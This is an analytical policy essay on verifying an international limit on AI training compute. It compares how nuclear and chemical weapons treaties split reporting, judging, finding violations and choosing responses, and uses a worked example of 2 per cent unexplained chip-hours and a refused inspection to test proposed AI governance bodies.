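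Suppose a country has declared a million H100-equivalents, which gives it 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The verifier reports that it can't explain 2 per cent of them, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and that the country refused one inspection. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second per chip, the unexplained hours could supply about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is enough for about 20 training runs at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, but only a fiftieth of a run at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

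Engineers can produce this report and, with an agreed error limit, say whether the gap is suspicious. Whether the refusal broke the agreement is a legal question, since the country may have had a right to protect that site. The response depends on what other governments fear and what they are willing to risk.

### How existing treaties divide the work

| Treaty system | Reports measurements | Judges the fit | Finds a violation | Chooses the response |
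|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA secretariat | IAEA secretariat | IAEA Board of Governors | Board, Security Council |
| Nuclear test ban (not yet in force) | Test-ban organisation's secretariat | Each state | Each state, or the Executive Council after an inspection | Conference of member states |
| Chemical weapons | OPCW secretariat | OPCW secretariat | Executive Council or Conference of member states | Conference, or the UN in grave cases |
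| US–Russian arms treaties | Each government | Each government | Each government | Each government |

The IAEA's secretariat inspects nuclear facilities and draws yearly conclusions about each country. Its wording reflects the distinction between the correctness and the completeness of a country's declarations. For some countries, it concludes only that the nuclear material they declared remained in peaceful use. For countries that allow wider access, it can eventually conclude that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

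The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and normally decides by majority vote, formally determines whether a country has committed a violation. The Board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can also report a country if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material is missing. A country can therefore face consequences for leaving too much doubt, even if nobody has proved a violation.

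This system was tested in 1993, when North Korea refused an inspection. The IAEA had asked in February to inspect two undeclared sites there, a request that Scher and colleagues trace to intelligence from member states. On 1 April, after the refusal, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance. The Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

The test-ban organisation has a narrower role. Its secretariat collects data from a worldwide network of seismic and other stations and sends member states the raw data and its own analysis. It can use agreed criteria to filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the states. When North Korea tested nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017, the secretariat reported the time, place and size of each event, and governments called them nuclear tests. If the treaty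 enters into force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council will have to approve each on-site inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's inspectors report to the Executive Council, which can find a problem and set a deadline for fixing it, as it did with Syria. Suspending a member's rights, or recommending sanctions, is up to the Conference of all member states. (Scher and colleagues attribute the power to recommend sanctions to the Executive Council, but the convention gives it to the Conference.)

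The convention has an unusual rule for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither of those two members may vote. This makes a challenge inspection very hard to block, although no state appears to have ever requested one.

The United States and Russia had no such institutions for their bilateral treaties. Under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, each side inspected the other, used its own satellites and decided for itself whether the other was complying. A joint commission discussed disputes but could not settle them over either side's objection. According to IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, the two sides opened only part of their arsenals to inspection, and even that took decades of negotiation and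 trust-building.

### Certification by the technical body

The case for letting inspectors certify compliance is that they can apply the same test to allies and rivals. If they publish their methods in advance, they will also find it harder to change the standard once they know who has failed. A government that wanted to overlook an ally's violation would have to explain why it disagreed with the inspectors.

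Setting an error limit involves a political choice. Suppose the monthly account of chip-hours has a standard error of 1 per cent and the errors follow a normal distribution. A compliant country will then show an unexplained gap of 2 per cent or more in about 2.3 per cent of its accounts. A verifier that accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of accounts would refuse to certify a country with a 2 per cent gap. A verifier that accepts them in only 1 per cent would certify it, because it would raise the alarm only at a gap of about 2.3 per cent. Both would be using the same data correctly, but the certificate alone would not show that the result depended on this choice.

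Governments could answer this objection by choosing the error limits themselves and writing them into the agreement, leaving inspectors only the arithmetic. This works for the 2 per cent but not for the refused inspection, which has no standard error. A technical body can properly say only that it could not check the site and that its conclusion does not cover whatever was there. If it had to answer yes or no, it would be guessing at the country's motives.

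Governments can also put pressure on the officials who certify compliance. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, accusing him of mismanagement. His supporters thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states voted him out, and an international labour tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. Fixed terms and secure funding make such pressure harder to apply, but a technical body still depends on governments for its budget and access.

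An independent body would also have to be set up before it could certify compliance. IPG-Journal notes that governments could in theory have set up independent international laboratories to assess cybersecurity weaknesses, but mistrust and differing interests among the great powers prevented it. An AI inspectorate would need access to much more sensitive facilities.

### Certification by vote

A council of governments can consider what an error limit leaves out, such as a country's past behaviour or whether a finding of non-compliance would end its cooperation. Its members also have a stake in the outcome, because their own citizens would be less safe if a false accusation caused the agreement to collapse. An inspector is responsible only for applying the formula correctly.

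The usual complaint about political bodies is that governments vote for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed renewing its mandate in November 2017. Votes can also cost a country money. In 1990 Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen soon afterwards.

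In the example, suppose a council of 15 states needs ten votes to find a violation. Six members that are allies of the country or depend on it for trade could block that finding. They could argue that 2 per cent might be an error and that the country deserved more time to arrange the inspection, without having to say the evidence was wrong.

More time could be dangerous, because the unexplained chip-hours equal the full output of 20,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. The IAEA's secretariat reported in November 2003 that Iran had failed for many years to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005, after Britain, France and Germany had spent almost two years trying to negotiate a solution. The delay may have been reasonable diplomacy, but in 22 months 20,000 chips could complete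 more than 40 such training runs.

Better voting rules can reduce the problem. The Conference that suspended Syria's rights needed a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not block it alone. In 2018, after the Security Council's team closed, OPCW members voted to let the organization's secretariat identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Members kept control of the response but gave part of the job of determining violations to investigators whom no single government could veto. Russia objected that this exceeded the convention and rejected the investigators' conclusions that blamed Syria.

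### Automatic penalties

The parties could instead agree on consequences that follow automatically from specified facts, without a vote. For example, an unexplained gap of 2 per cent or more, or a refused inspection, might pause all the country's declared AI chips for a day. Nobody could then trade a favourable verdict for something else, and a violator would know the penalty in advance. The pause could also begin while a forbidden training run was still in progress.

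The difficulty is that an automatic rule punishes innocent mistakes as quickly as violations. In the example, an honest country has a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in any one month. If the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm over a year is

> 1 − (1 − 0.023)<sup>12</sup> ≈ 24 per cent

Each time, it would lose 24 million chip-hours, more than the 14.4 million in question. A country that expects this about once every four years may not sign, and one that has already signed may stop reporting candidly.

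The rule could require two bad months in a row. The chance of a false alarm over a year would then fall to about 0.6 per cent, but a real violator would have another month before triggering the rule. The improvement also depends on errors being independent from month to month, and a badly calibrated power meter would probably give the same wrong reading both times. A party could also avoid a fixed trigger indefinitely by keeping its unexplained hours just below 2 per cent every month.

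Automatic rules make more sense for steps that place little burden on an honest party. A gap of 2 per cent could automatically require the country to preserve its logs, answer questions within a few days and accept extra sampling. If the country refused, it could have to offer another way of settling the matter, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires when a state limits inspectors' access. A country that was only protecting a military site could let inspectors see covered equipment or measure the building's power supply. Governments would still decide on any serious penalty, but they would have better evidence, and the country would have had less time to continue any violation.

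### Each government judges for itself

Many governments would probably insist on deciding for themselves whether a rival's compliance was good enough for their security. Harack and colleagues reflect this in their definition of verifiability as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether other states are complying. A shared technical body might supply the data, but each government would draw its own conclusion.

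Two governments can therefore draw incompatible conclusions from the same report. Suppose everyone agrees that a 2 per cent gap and a refusal are together five times as likely from a cheating country as from an honest one. By the same reasoning as in the Iraqi case, a government that put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent before the report would now put it at 21 per cent, and one that started at 40 per cent would now put it at 77 per cent. The first might ask for an explanation while the second prepared to leave the agreement.

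New START broke down after a dispute over compliance between its two parties. In August 2022 Russia stopped inspections of its nuclear forces, saying that Western travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. The United States denied this, and in January 2023 it declared Russia in violation. Russia suspended its participation the next month. There was no neutral finding, so other countries had only the two governments' competing accounts.

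Letting each country judge compliance for itself also favours those with satellites and spies. A small state could receive the test-ban organisation's data and still lack the specialists to interpret it. The secretariat's analysis helps, and regional groups could pool their experts, but most countries would probably follow a powerful ally's judgement.

However, under the other designs too, governments decide for themselves when the accused is a great power. No council could force the United States or China to accept a finding, or stop the other from resuming training. A formal finding might still influence third countries, for example by leading a chip supplier to stop deliveries. The supplier would be more likely to act if it trusted the body that issued the finding, which is a reason to separate the technical report from the vote. Governments could then see what the inspectors found even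 if the vote failed.

### Two proposals for AI

Scher and colleagues propose two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations, track chips and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, approve challenge inspections and decide whether a party had broken the agreement. Other countries could raise concerns and join discussions at the Council's invitation, but they could not vote. The paper argues that such a small council could act flexibly and would reflect where power over AI lies.

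The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft makes no exception for when a member is itself accused. If the country in the example were China, it could avoid the inspection by withholding its consent in the Council, then block a finding that it had violated the agreement. The paper models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless a large majority stops them, but its own inspections would require both governments to agree.

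The draft compensates by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. The two would also exchange data and judge each other's compliance themselves, much as they would under a bilateral treaty. The Council's formal findings would matter mainly for other countries. If the country in the example were a third state, the United States and China could together order an inspection. If it refused, they could require closer monitoring, demand that it give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend more drastic "protective actions". A third state might reasonably object that the two most capable AI developers could enforce rules against it that neither could enforce against the other.

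Scher and colleagues also propose a faster process, in which an accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days to reply. Even the faster process may be too slow for their own limit, because 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 35 hours, before the acknowledgement was due.

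In a few cases, the technical body could act before the Council. Its director-general could immediately lower a training threshold if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. This simplifies a finding of noncompliance, but a developer that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its FLOP would have to rebut this very serious presumption.

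In War on the Rocks, Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, with a technical secretariat that the two countries would govern jointly. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive limited reports from these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access (a visit in which the host may protect unrelated secrets) if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

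This settles part of the political argument before anyone is under suspicion. If the agreement defined a 2 per cent gap as significant, the country in the example could not later call it trivial. The consequences could start with closer inspection and rise to a loss of access to the other side's market. But Daley does not say how a jointly governed body would resolve a factual dispute, such as whether the missing hours were idle time that a broken meter failed to record. If both sides had equal representation, the body could split evenly. He acknowledges that even a perfect cryptographic protocol would not settle who should adjudicate ambiguous evidence.

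Both proposals would work better if the secretariat could publish its measurements and its uncertainty without either government's approval. Neither government could then hide from the other, or from third countries, that 14.4 million chip-hours were unexplained. The inspected party would have to agree to that disclosure in advance, which may be easier if the report contains only totals.

### Auditors and voluntary promises

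Domestic systems face the same division of roles, although a government can compel a company in a way that no treaty body can compel a great power. In the United States, much of the work may fall to private auditors. Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. A legal duty to be audited prevents a company from skipping the audit, but the company may still look for a lenient auditor. A registry can help the public see who the auditors are, and it could help the state exclude those who sign unsound reports if the law gave it that power.

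The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page text about four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that these would include an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt these measures. Their firmest promise, which uses the word "will", is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

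The article's author used to negotiate security agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord doesn't meet this test, because it compels nobody to change their behaviour. An auditor might report measurements and judge whether they fit a company's claims, but the accord gives nobody the authority to find a violation or impose a penalty. Trump said it involved a lot of "self-policing" and called it "morally binding".

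China relies more on state regulators. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, tells The Indian Express in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that officials can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. No outside evaluator has a right to continuous access while a company is developing a model. China's newest safety framework asks developers to check safety during training, but is only guidance. Zhao contrasts this with Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside laboratories, which US law does not require either.

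The Chinese rules apply to companies that serve the public, so they might not cover models that a company or ministry uses only internally. An international verifier would particularly want to know about such models. Washington would not accept a Chinese regulator's certificate alone as proof that China had complied, and Beijing would probably not accept an American auditor's. The records behind the certificates could still be useful if both sides agreed on how to test them.

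### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US–China dialogue does not appear to have taken up verifying limits on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cited China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that American export controls were not on the AI agenda, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering".

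War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the planned incident channel has any means of verification or enforcement. It describes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than as arms control.

Through an incident channel, each government would report on itself. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. The channel would cover some of the first act, reporting, but neither government could check whether the other's reports were true or complete.

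By November the agenda had widened slightly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Agreeing on how to test a model would help prepare for verification, because inspectors from both sides would need a common method, but it would not reveal how much compute either side was using. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

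Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that these limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Technical work could go further than the diplomacy. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear history to recommend preparing the technical side now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. These experts could work through hypothetical reports, like the one about the missing 2 per cent, to find out where they disagree on the measurements and where only their governments disagree.
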